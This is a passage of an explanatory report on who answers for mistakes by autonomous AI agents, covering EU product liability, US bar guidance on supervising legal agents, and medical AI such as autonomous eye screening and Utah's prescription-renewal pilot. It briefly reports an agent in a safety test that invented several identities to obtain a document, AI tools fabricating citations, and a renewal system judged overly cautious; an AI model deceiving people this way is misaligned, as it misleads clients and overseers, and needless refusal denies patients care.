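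Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates has this control. It may avoid liability if it supplied a safety update that the owner failed to install.

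The Directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias saw unpredictability as a reason to excuse the maker, whereas the Directive treats the decision to build an unpredictable product as the maker's responsibility.

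If an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the recitals treat the modified version as reaching the market at that moment, and a new ten-year limit on claims begins. An agent sold in November 2026 and substantially modified by an update the following January would therefore probably come under the new rules. A company that makes such a modification outside the manufacturer's control and then puts the product into service takes on a manufacturer's liability. This could include an office that rebuilds an agent for purposes its seller never foresaw.

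The Directive does not help the client with the warehouse. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. An extra year's rent is pure economic loss, which does not by itself give rise to a claim under the Directive. Much of the harm that office agents can do is also purely economic. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. An autonomous system that misdiagnoses a patient is more likely to fall under the Directive.

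The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, a kind of harm the revised Product Liability Directive already covers. People who lose only money still depend on their contracts and on national law.

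### What autonomy changes

Autonomy often changes who ends up answering for a mistake and what the parties have to prove, but it seldom determines whether anybody answers at all. The client with the warehouse would complain to the same firm whether an agent or a fixed program had got the date wrong.

| Claim against | If the fixed program got the date wrong | If the agent got the date wrong |
|---|---|---|
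| The lawyer | The lawyer should have compared the date with the signed lease | The lawyer should have checked the amendment, and could see that the agent relied on it |
| The firm, as employer and deployer | It should have tested the program or checked its list | It gave the agent too much freedom or too little supervision, and better safeguards would have prevented the loss |
| The developer | A particular rule in the code was faulty | The design made such mistakes too likely, although nobody can point to a faulty rule |
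| The insurer | The policy covers the mistake | The policy covers it even though an agent chose the steps |

In a dispute over the fixed program, attention soon turns to whoever wrote the rule, but if the agent did the work, it shifts towards the people who decided what the agent could do and who would check it, and towards the developer that keeps updating it. In the agent's case, the parties have to argue about which safeguards would have been reasonable and what those safeguards would have caught.

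Records therefore matter more with an agent. If the firm's log shows that the unsigned amendment never appeared on the approval screen, the lawyer has a good answer to the accusation of carelessness, and the firm has to explain why it used a screen that left the amendment out. Without a log, the clearest evidence may be the lawyer's name on the approval.

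## How lawyers' professional rules draw the line

When a client complains about a late notice, a professional body may ask what the lawyer did before approving it. Each US state has its own rules for lawyers. Most follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a national membership body. The Model Rules are not binding until a state adopts them. State bars also publish opinions and guidance on new situations. These are usually advisory, but a lawyer who ignored them would find it harder to argue that their conduct was reasonable.

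### Competence, supervision and candour

Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, which means having the knowledge and skill that the work reasonably needs and preparing for it thoroughly. A comment to the rule adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers who help with legal work, such as paralegals. A firm's partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that these people will act in line with the lawyers' own duties. A lawyer who directly supervises a paralegal has a similar duty. The lawyer is responsible for the paralegal's misconduct only if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it, or found out while they could still limit the harm and did nothing.

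Rule 3.3, on candour to courts, bars a lawyer from making a false statement of fact or law to a court and requires them to correct an important one they have already made. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) gives two examples. A Colorado lawyer filed a motion with fictitious citations from an AI tool, learned they were fake, and didn't tell the court. The state disciplined him for failures of competence, diligence and candour. Minnesota's Attorney General did tell the court when he learned that an expert's declaration cited academic articles that an AI tool had invented, but the judge still struck out the declaration.

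The duty of candour to the court doesn't apply to the warehouse lease notice, because the notice goes to a landlord. The lawyer who approved it must still meet the rules on competence and supervision, which are less specific about how much checking is enough.

The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

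This advice is sensible for the date-extraction program, though the ABA doesn't say how large the smaller set should be, and even fifty contracts processed without an error would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent. The advice is less helpful for an AI agent, because testing its summaries shows how well it reads, but not whom it will write to when an amendment is missing. The ABA's committee knew that its advice might become outdated quickly and called AI tools "a rapidly moving target". Akerman (2025), a US law firm, observed that agents became prominent only after the opinion came out.

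### California's guidance on agents

After California's Supreme Court asked the state's bar to consider agents, the State Bar of California replaced its 2023 guidance with *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new guidance describes agentic systems as able to pursue goals, plan, select tools and carry out tasks "without immediate human intervention". Its examples include revising court documents over several rounds, preparing responses to the other side's requests for evidence, and dealing with prospective clients.

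This definition doesn't require learning, so it covers an agent with fixed weights. Akerman describes agents as learning by carrying out tasks, but many don't learn in any lasting way. Because updates can alter a system, the State Bar treats periodic reassessment as part of competence, though it sets no interval. Lawyers must also reassess a system before using it for a new kind of legal task. A firm that tested its agent on renewal dates in March would therefore have to reassess it before asking it to review rent increases in April, even if the vendor had changed nothing.

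It is less clear whether the State Bar's guidance covers the date-extraction program. The State Bar describes AI as software that relies on data or models "rather than fixed instructions alone", which would exclude the program. But it also extends the guidance to any computational system that generates outputs, recommendations or actions, which would include it. The classification makes little difference, because lawyers have to use all their technology competently. The lawyer is responsible for the program's list either way, though the program's fixed steps affect how much supervision it needs.

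The State Bar's main principle is that supervision must grow with "the degree of autonomy afforded to an AI system". "Afforded" refers to what the firm permits, so a firm can meet the requirement by adding checks or by giving the agent less freedom. An agent that can only save drafts needs fewer controls than the same agent with a working email account.

Some restrictions apply however good the agent is, and their wording varies with the task:

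- An agent may not make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, prepare and file court documents, or otherwise act as a client's representative without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review".
- It may not send client information outside the firm by itself without "appropriate safeguards and human review".
- It may not file documents with a court, communicate with the court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf autonomously. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to the court.

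The second restriction requires review by a person, not necessarily a lawyer, so a paralegal could presumably check the agent's email asking a client for a signed amendment. It is less clear whether someone must read every such email or could approve a standard text in advance. Reading each one is the safer interpretation, since an agent can put the wrong client's details into a good template. A lawyer has to supervise the warehouse notice under the first restriction, because the agent would be acting for the client by giving it.

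The State Bar also tells lawyers to limit what an agent can access. An agent with permanent access to email, calendars and client files might disclose one client's information while working for another. Under the guidance, if a partner tells an associate to let the agent send notices that nobody has read, the associate must use their own judgement and refuse if sending them would breach their professional duties.

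The guidance makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of it. Supervision is supposed to increase with the agent's autonomy, but the agent would have no autonomy if a lawyer had to approve every output and decision. The guidance makes more sense if the depth and timing of review can vary, so that a lawyer approves the notice before it goes out but looks through the agent's file searches afterwards. But the State Bar doesn't say this, and a cautious firm could read "all" literally.

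The guidance explains existing duties and isn't itself a rule. The State Bar of California has also released proposed amendments to the professional rules for comment.

### Supervising the agent or its supplier

Rule 5.3 clearly covers a human paralegal, but an AI agent is neither a lawyer nor a person. State bars have found different ways to make lawyers supervise it.

In a footnote, the State Bar of California says the duty of competence "requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". This duty falls on the lawyer who uses the agent. Under the separate rules on supervising people, managers must write policies for the agent's use and train the staff who work with it.

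Oregon's bar instead used Rule 5.3 in Formal Opinion 2026-208, a February 2026 opinion on agents that talk to prospective clients. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), an article on the Washington bar's blog, reports that the opinion answered "Yes, qualified" to whether lawyers may use them. Lawyers must understand how the agent responds to particular prompts and monitor it so that it doesn't appear to take someone on as a client, promise services the firm can't provide or guarantee a result. But the opinion applies Rule 5.3 to the company that provides the service and doesn't treat the agent as the lawyer's assistant.

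Suppose a tenant visits the firm's website at midnight, and the intake agent assures her that the firm will get her out of her lease. Under Oregon's approach, the supervision rule focuses on how the firm chose the supplier, what the contract required and whether the firm monitored the service. California's approach focuses on whether the lawyer understood what the agent might say and had suitable controls. In this case, a firm that met the expectations of one approach would probably have met those of the other.

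The two approaches differ more when a firm builds its own agent. The only outside provider for Rule 5.3 to cover may be the company that supplies the underlying model. The duty of competence still applies, and Oregon requires it too, but Rule 5.3 adds little. California's approach also applies to a solo lawyer with no staff to supervise.

Oregon's approach has the advantage of involving the supplier, which usually controls updates and may be the only party that knows about them. The approaches are compatible, so a firm that buys an agent would do well to follow both.

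Florida took a position between them in 2024. CLEAR's *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI* lists the questions the Florida Bar set out to answer, including whether lawyers must supervise generative AI under the standard for nonlawyer assistants. In the resulting Opinion 24-1, the bar acknowledged that Florida's rule defines an assistant as a person, but found many of the same standards useful for AI. By this analogy, a lawyer should check an AI system's draft much as they would check an inexperienced or overconfident assistant's.

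Competence is the best basis of the three because it applies no matter who made the agent and doesn't depend on how closely software resembles an employee. It also makes it harder for the lawyer to blame the agent. Under Rule 5.3, a supervising lawyer isn't to blame when a well-trained paralegal does something foolish anyway, but if the agent is the lawyer's tool, a letter it writes is the lawyer's own work. Even then, competence requires only reasonable care.

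### Washington, Alabama and New York

The Washington State Bar Association separates agentic AI, which acts as an agent for its user, from "autonomous AI", a future form that may work with substantial independence. It avoids precise definitions because the technology changes quickly. The law office's agent would presumably count as agentic, even if it sent letters nobody had read.

In Washington's opinion, supervision mainly means training the people who use AI tools and examining the contracts and safeguards of the companies that supply them, both of which can happen before the agent starts work. For what happens later, the opinion relies on other duties, which require lawyers to check a tool's output and not give up their professional judgement to it.

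Its imagined cases show how the duties overlap. Anne, a senior partner, introduces a research tool with a short email and leaves her staff to work out the rest. Gabe uses it to write a motion and doesn't check the result. Anne, who is busy with a trial, glances at the motion and files it, so neither of them has properly reviewed it. The judge finds several cases misquoted. Another lawyer, Lola, uses a tool that her firm has tested and that is usually right, so she becomes complacent about checking it. Washington uses Lola's case to explain what lawyers should tell clients, but it is also a fair description of automation bias.

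The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), issued as Formal Opinion 2026-01, mentions agentic AI by name and holds that AI creates no new ethical duties. Existing duties apply in these new circumstances to every Alabama lawyer who uses AI for clients, including those who work alone and have fewer resources than a large firm. This keeps the rules stable, because Alabama won't need a new one for each product. But a duty to supervise the agent competently doesn't specify whether a lawyer in a small office should read all of the agent's letters or a tenth of them.

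New York has made more distinctions. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. According to Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, the association wants the guidelines to help keep legal decisions "in human hands". Guideline 9D groups the supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems, subjects that California and Oregon handle differently. A separate guideline, 9E, is headed "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act".

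That heading emphasises what a firm has authorised a system to do. Its ordinary meaning could include the date-extraction program if the firm let the program send its own reminders to clients. This would be a good place to draw the line, because a wrong date is more urgent in a client's inbox than in an internal list, however simple the software.

Some New York lawyers want the national rules to change as well. In 2024, the New York City Bar's ethics committee thought lawyers needed guardrails rather than new rules that "could stymie developments" (NY Daily Record, 2024). By August 2026, a committee of the same association was calling for a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Such a framework would help a firm whose clients have leases in five states, if the states adopted it.

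### Florida's proposed prohibitions

Florida may go further and forbid some uses of agents. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, describes a proposed opinion under which agents should never take depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Under the proposal, lawyers should also tell clients when they are talking to an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer.

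The proposal wasn't in force in early December 2026, and its text could still change. The Florida Bar's review committee on professional ethics was due to vote on it in the second week of the month, and the board of governors was likely to hold a final vote in the spring. The Florida Bar's earlier *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1 Regarding Lawyers' use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* invited comments from members before the board considered it.

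The proposal gives an example of how a modest instruction can expand. A lawyer asks an agent to manage a calendar. The agent then assigns other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, contact the people invited and draft agendas. The lawyer has thus delegated the recording of confidential conversations without realizing it.

A strong argument for a complete ban is that it doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, which the experiments on automation bias show to be unreliable. In a negotiation, approval may also come too late, because the other side will remember a lower figure that the agent has already hinted at.

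The ban on activities that need a lawyer's judgement is much harder to apply. Choosing which amendment governs the warehouse lease calls for judgement, but it is also one of the most useful things the agent does. If the ban allows the agent to propose an answer for the lawyer to decide on, the agent can still do most office work. If not, it can do little more than the date-extraction program. The first reading seems more likely, since lawyers have always let juniors suggest answers to questions that a senior lawyer must decide.

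Florida's rule on court documents does not depend on how autonomous an AI system is, or on whether a citation came from an AI agent, a colleague or a textbook. State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule* explains that a lawyer's signature now states that the lawyer has verified the legal authorities in the document, including any that AI produced. LaGrone (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*, reports that the requirement also applies to people who represent themselves and that those who breach it face sanctions.

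### Auditing every step or setting limits

If a lawyer must check everything an agent does, the agent may not save any time. Suppose the agent takes 50 steps on each of 1,000 contracts. A lawyer spending ten seconds on each step would need about 139 hours, while reading every contract at three minutes each would take 50 hours. The client may also pay for the checking, because California lets lawyers charge for time they actually spend reviewing AI output.

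Checking every step can also mean repeating the agent's reasoning. To confirm that it chose the right amendment, the lawyer has to read the lease and the amendments, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Ten seconds isn't enough for that, so the lawyer would probably click through, leaving a record of approvals for steps they hadn't properly checked.

Another criticism is that lawyers' rules on supervision don't suit software. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026), the chairman of Akerman and its director of AI governance, write that the profession designed its framework for people and "bounded tools", and that an agent is neither. It has no licence to lose and no judgement to train, yet it acts across a whole piece of work. They argue that a lawyer now has to supervise a system of delegated decisions instead of a single answer.

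Agents do differ from junior staff in several ways. A supervisor can check a paralegal's work less closely after the first few months because the paralegal is still the same person, but an agent that has performed well may not do so after its next update. A paralegal who misunderstands an instruction makes a few mistakes before someone notices, while an agent can repeat the misunderstanding in hundreds of letters in a morning. And a paralegal who can't obtain a document will usually ask for help, whereas the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test invented several identities.

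But this is a better argument against treating an agent exactly like a junior than against the rules themselves. As Meyers and Adler note, the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 in 2012 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", and extended its comments to services that use technology. For software, "reasonable efforts" could mean test contracts, a restricted email account and a log that the agent can't edit, instead of weekly meetings and marked-up drafts. The rules allow these measures but don't specify which to use.

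National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) offers a reply to both criticisms, arguing that once AI can act, lawyers must control "what it is allowed to do" as well as check what it wrote. For the law office, this would mean setting access limits before the agent starts and reserving the lawyer's time for formal notices and other steps with serious consequences.

If 150 of the 1,000 contracts need a notice and the lawyer spends ten minutes on each notice, approval takes 25 hours. That is half the time needed to read all the contracts at three minutes each, and the lawyer spends more than three times as long on each notice as on each contract.

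This is a good way to prevent an agent from taking the wrong action, but if the agent wrongly decides against a notice, the lawyer has nothing to approve. The office would therefore need extra hours to check a sample of the other 850 contracts.

Whether this arrangement would satisfy California depends on how literally the word "all" is read. The arrangement fits the principle that supervision should grow with autonomy, as well as the three specific restrictions, but not a literal duty to review and approve every output and decision. If California's bar wants firms to set limits and approve the important steps, it should say so, because the literal duty encourages hurried approval of everything.

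### Garfield and the English approach

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates individual solicitors and also authorises law firms, so it can examine how a firm plans to supervise its AI before the firm takes on clients. In May 2025 the SRA announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, from the first reminder letter onwards.

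The SRA checked how the firm would ensure the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may take a step only with the client's approval, and it may not propose case law, where language models are particularly likely to invent things. Named solicitors remain accountable for the service. Philip Young, a co-founder, planned to check every output at first and only a sample later.

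These conditions make Garfield much less autonomous than the phrase "AI law firm" suggests. They also give an important role to the client, who can confirm that an invoice is unpaid and that they want to pursue the debtor. Most clients can't tell whether a claim form is legally correct, so their approval protects their right to decide but does little to catch legal errors. The firm has to catch those through its own quality checks.

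Young would want to move to sampling because Garfield charged as little as £2 for a polite reminder letter. If a solicitor's time costs £60 an hour, a low estimate, three minutes of review costs £3. Reviewing every letter would make the service unprofitable, and businesses with small debts might then get no legal help. The case for sampling is strong for these letters, because the task is narrow and a mistaken reminder is easy to correct, but it would be weaker for court documents.

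English solicitors have much the same general duty as American lawyers. A solicitor who supervises others remains accountable for the work done through them and must supervise it effectively. An American bar usually considers a lawyer's supervision after a complaint, while the SRA could examine Garfield's plans in advance. An established firm that buys an agent later needs no new authorisation, so its plans don't get the same advance check. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, published a report on agentic AI in October 2026.

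### What the contract agent could do

The table shows how the American rules with the clearest limits, and the conditions on Garfield, would apply to the renewals agent. Those conditions bind only Garfield, so the last column applies them by analogy.

| What the agent does | California's guidance | Florida's court rule and proposed opinion | Garfield's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists renewal dates for a lawyer | Yes, with verification | Probably yes | Yes, with quality checks |
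| Puts a reminder in a lawyer's calendar | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| Emails a client for a signed amendment | After human review | Probably yes, if the client knows it is AI | Yes, with quality checks |
| Drafts a notice for a lawyer to approve | Yes | Probably yes | Yes, if the client also approves |
| Sends a formal notice by itself | No | No, if giving notice needs a lawyer's judgement | Only after the client approves |
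| Negotiates a claim for unpaid rent | Only with a lawyer's supervision and review | Never | Only steps the client approves |
| Files a claim in court | Only after a lawyer approves it | A lawyer must sign and verify the authorities | Only after the client approves, and without proposing case law |

Oregon's opinion would let the agent answer enquiries from new tenants and collect their leases, as long as the firm monitored what the agent promised them. The opinion concerns intake and doesn't decide who may send a notice. Washington has no list of forbidden tasks, so a firm there would have to show that it understood the agent, trained its staff, vetted the supplier and checked the work. Alabama's insistence on existing duties suggests a similar approach.

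Most of these limits concern something the agent sends, files or says. California's requirement to review "decisions" can also cover a contract for which the agent decides to do nothing. A lawyer in California who reads only the agent's drafts could therefore fail to meet this requirement, even if every letter the lawyer approved was sound.

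## How medicine draws the line

When an AI agent decides that a client needs no letter, the lawyer has nothing to approve. A doctor is in much the same position when a screening program finds no disease, yet some programs are already allowed to report that result without a doctor reading the test. Medicine has also classified its AI software in more detail than law has, partly because American doctors need a code for each service they bill.

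### Three categories for billing

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains these codes, called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). Appendix S of the code book classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Companies consult it when they apply for a new code, and the AMA hopes it will also help physicians judge how much oversight a program needs.

Under the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), assistive software detects relevant data, such as signs of heart trouble in an electrocardiogram, without analysing it. Augmentative software analyses or measures data, for instance by estimating blood flow in the coronary arteries from a scan. In both cases a physician or other qualified professional must interpret the result and write the report. Autonomous software, for example in retinal imaging, interprets the data and reaches its own conclusion with no physician involved at the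 time.

This wording is about to change. According to HLC's *A changing paradigm of procedure coding for software-based services*, a committee began revising the appendix in 2025. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026) records that the panel in charge of the codes accepted the revision in May 2026, effective January 2027. Applicants had found it hard to tell assistive software from augmentative, as the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains, and physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret a result themselves. The revision distinguishes the two categories by whether the software derives a "parameter", such as a score or a classification. The table summarises the revised text in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*.

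| Category | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Supplies relevant data without a score or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | Produces a new measure, such as a risk score, but doesn't interpret it | Uses the measure in managing the patient, and may adjust the software's settings |
| Autonomous, Level I | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
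| Autonomous, Level II | Recommends an action and goes ahead unless someone stops it | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it |
| Autonomous, Level III | Starts treatment or other management by itself | Reviews how it performs, usually over several interventions, and intervenes if necessary |

The three autonomous levels roughly match stages on the ten-level list for undersea vehicles. At Level I, the software counts as autonomous because it interprets the data, even though a physician still decides what to do. By the same reasoning, a law office's agent that works out which amendment governs a lease and recommends giving notice would be autonomous even if a lawyer approved every letter.

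The revision is vaguer about augmentative software than the 2025 edition. It no longer states that a physician must interpret and report every result. Instead, it says the software may or may not need a physician's input while it runs, and that existing codes usually cover the related work, for example as part of an ordinary consultation. This makes sense for billing because it avoids paying twice for the same work, but it gives hospitals less guidance on who has to look at the score.

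Whether software learns in use doesn't affect its classification under Appendix S, so a program that never changes can be autonomous. The appendix also uses "automatically" to describe how an algorithm gets from input to output, which makes autonomous software automatic by definition. Few of the codes seem to be for autonomous software so far. The panel has accepted 43 classified codes for 2021 to 2028, and the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* describes all the AI codes added for 2025 as augmentative.

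### Six levels for robots

Surgeons needed a different scale, because a robot can injure a patient without interpreting anything. *Medical robotics* (Yang et al., 2017) proposed six levels. At Level 0 the robot only follows its operator's movements. At Level 1 it gives some guidance, such as holding an instrument back from a nerve, while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At Level 2 the surgeon hands over a single task, for example by marking where a row of stitches should go and watching while the robot sews. At Level 3 the robot works out strategies, and the surgeon chooses one or approves the robot's choice. A Level 4 robot, much like a surgeon in training, makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision. A Level 5 robot needs no human.

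Yang's scale classifies systems by who controls an act, while Appendix S classifies them by who interprets the data. The stitching robot at Level 2 of Yang's scale has no obvious place in Appendix S, because stitching is not diagnosis. A program that diagnoses eye disease from a photograph fits Yang's scale just as badly.

Yang and colleagues also pointed out that a robot at Level 5, or perhaps Level 4, would be a medical device that practises medicine. This creates a legal difficulty in the United States, where the FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. The same difficulty arose in Utah in 2026 over software that has no physical contact with patients.

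### Mammograms with AI support

The best evidence for AI as an assistant comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, a program first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

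Screening with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that radiologists did 44 per cent less reading with AI support.

The first result looks better than it is. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, which was almost the same size. Before their next screening, another 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other learned that they had cancer. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and a few might never have harmed anyone. The trial does show that the new arrangement took far less work and was no worse at preventing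 cancers between screenings, which was the outcome the trial was designed to test.

A radiologist read every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back, so the program was assisting in the ordinary sense. Under the revised Appendix S, it would probably count as augmentative because it produces a score. But that score also determined whether a mammogram got a second reader, and nobody approved this case by case. If a cancer got a low score, only one radiologist read the mammogram, and studies of automation bias suggest that the score may have reassured that radiologist. The trial's results suggest that any such losses were small compared with the gains, at least with this program and these radiologists.

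### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many never make the separate appointment. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore by the US company Digital Diagnostics, brings the test to the clinic where they already go. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software checks that the pictures are good enough. It then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. In 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to make such a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

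The authorisation rested on a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. Specialists at an independent reading centre assessed the same patients from more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, the device detected 87.2 per cent of those who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not. The targets, set in advance, were 85 and 82.5 per cent.

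Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the device would refer 87 of them and miss 13, who would be asked to come back in a year. It would also refer about 84 healthy people, so nearly half of its referrals would be unnecessary. An eye specialist would examine everyone it referred, but nobody would look at the photographs of the 13 it missed. Testing every year offers some protection because the disease usually develops slowly.

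Later results have been mixed. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee et al., 2021) compared seven algorithms from five companies on retinal photographs of nearly 24,000 US veterans. The share of disease they detected ranged from 51 to 86 per cent, so a clinic can't assume one company's accuracy from another's. The study doesn't overturn the 2018 trial, because it did not identify which result belonged to which product, and its patients and photographs differed from those in the trial.

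The case for the device depends as much on access as on accuracy. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an on-the-spot test or an ordinary referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the test, which is unsurprising because they were already in the clinic, while only 22 per cent of the second group had an eye examination within six months. The more useful finding is that 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal result went on to see a specialist, and a more accurate algorithm would not have helped the nine who did not.

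The device makes its own diagnosis, but its maker fixed the task and the algorithm does not learn from the patients it tests. It therefore meets the strict definition's condition about working without supervision but not the one about changing over time. It also can't choose to order a blood test or telephone the patient. It is the standard example of autonomy in Appendix S, probably at Level I because someone at the clinic still has to arrange the referral. Because the device doesn't learn, a clinic can rely on a trial of the version it uses until the maker updates it, perhaps under a change control plan.

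### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has let software go beyond diagnosis. In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. State law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time so the state can see how a product performs.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the medicine still works. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

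The list originally contained 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The list includes statins, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which treats headaches.

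The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of review:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
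- After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Utah thus planned to require approval before each action at first, then review of every action afterward, and finally review of only a sample. In Appendix S terms, the system would go from roughly Level I to roughly Level III with no change to its software.

The state later made the first step harder. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions within a group of drugs, and the state's agreement, before that group can move to the second phase. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals mostly of blood pressure tablets would provide little evidence about blood thinners. Even so, 250 renewals without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.2 per cent.

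Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in advance about seven months after the launch. According to the article, Doctronic would check only 10 per cent of cases in the next phase, which differs from the agreement. For the next 1,000 patients, that would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The initial term was due to end in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it.

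### What the first five months showed

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information about a case, a second physician reviewed it. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time. Physicians thought the system was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew.

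Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal for 72, about two of which satisfied neither physician. It escalated the other 28, about nine of them unnecessarily. In its reports, the state rated the risk from the disagreements it had seen by the spring as "minor-to-moderate" at most. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

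Slides from the State of Utah emphasise that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and worked from information that the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the system and both physicians could reach the same wrong answer. The state has started an independent evaluation, which will be more informative if its reviewers can see patients' medical records or speak to the patients.

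Doctronic's proposal also cites a company study of 500 telehealth consultations in which the system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases. This evidence is less relevant because a renewal system has to detect when an old prescription no longer suits a patient, and the study did not test that.

The original agreement also lists the measures to report but does not define an acceptable result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets stricter terms for a later pilot run by Legion Health, requiring more than 98 per cent agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000. Doctronic's early figures would fall short of the 98 per cent threshold, whether one counts only the first physician or both.

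One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning it this way might well spare patients some unnecessary delays. But it would also change the system after physicians had reviewed it, and the early results would be little evidence about the additional cases it approved.

### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started. In April, the board asked the state to suspend it immediately, in a letter signed by eleven members. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

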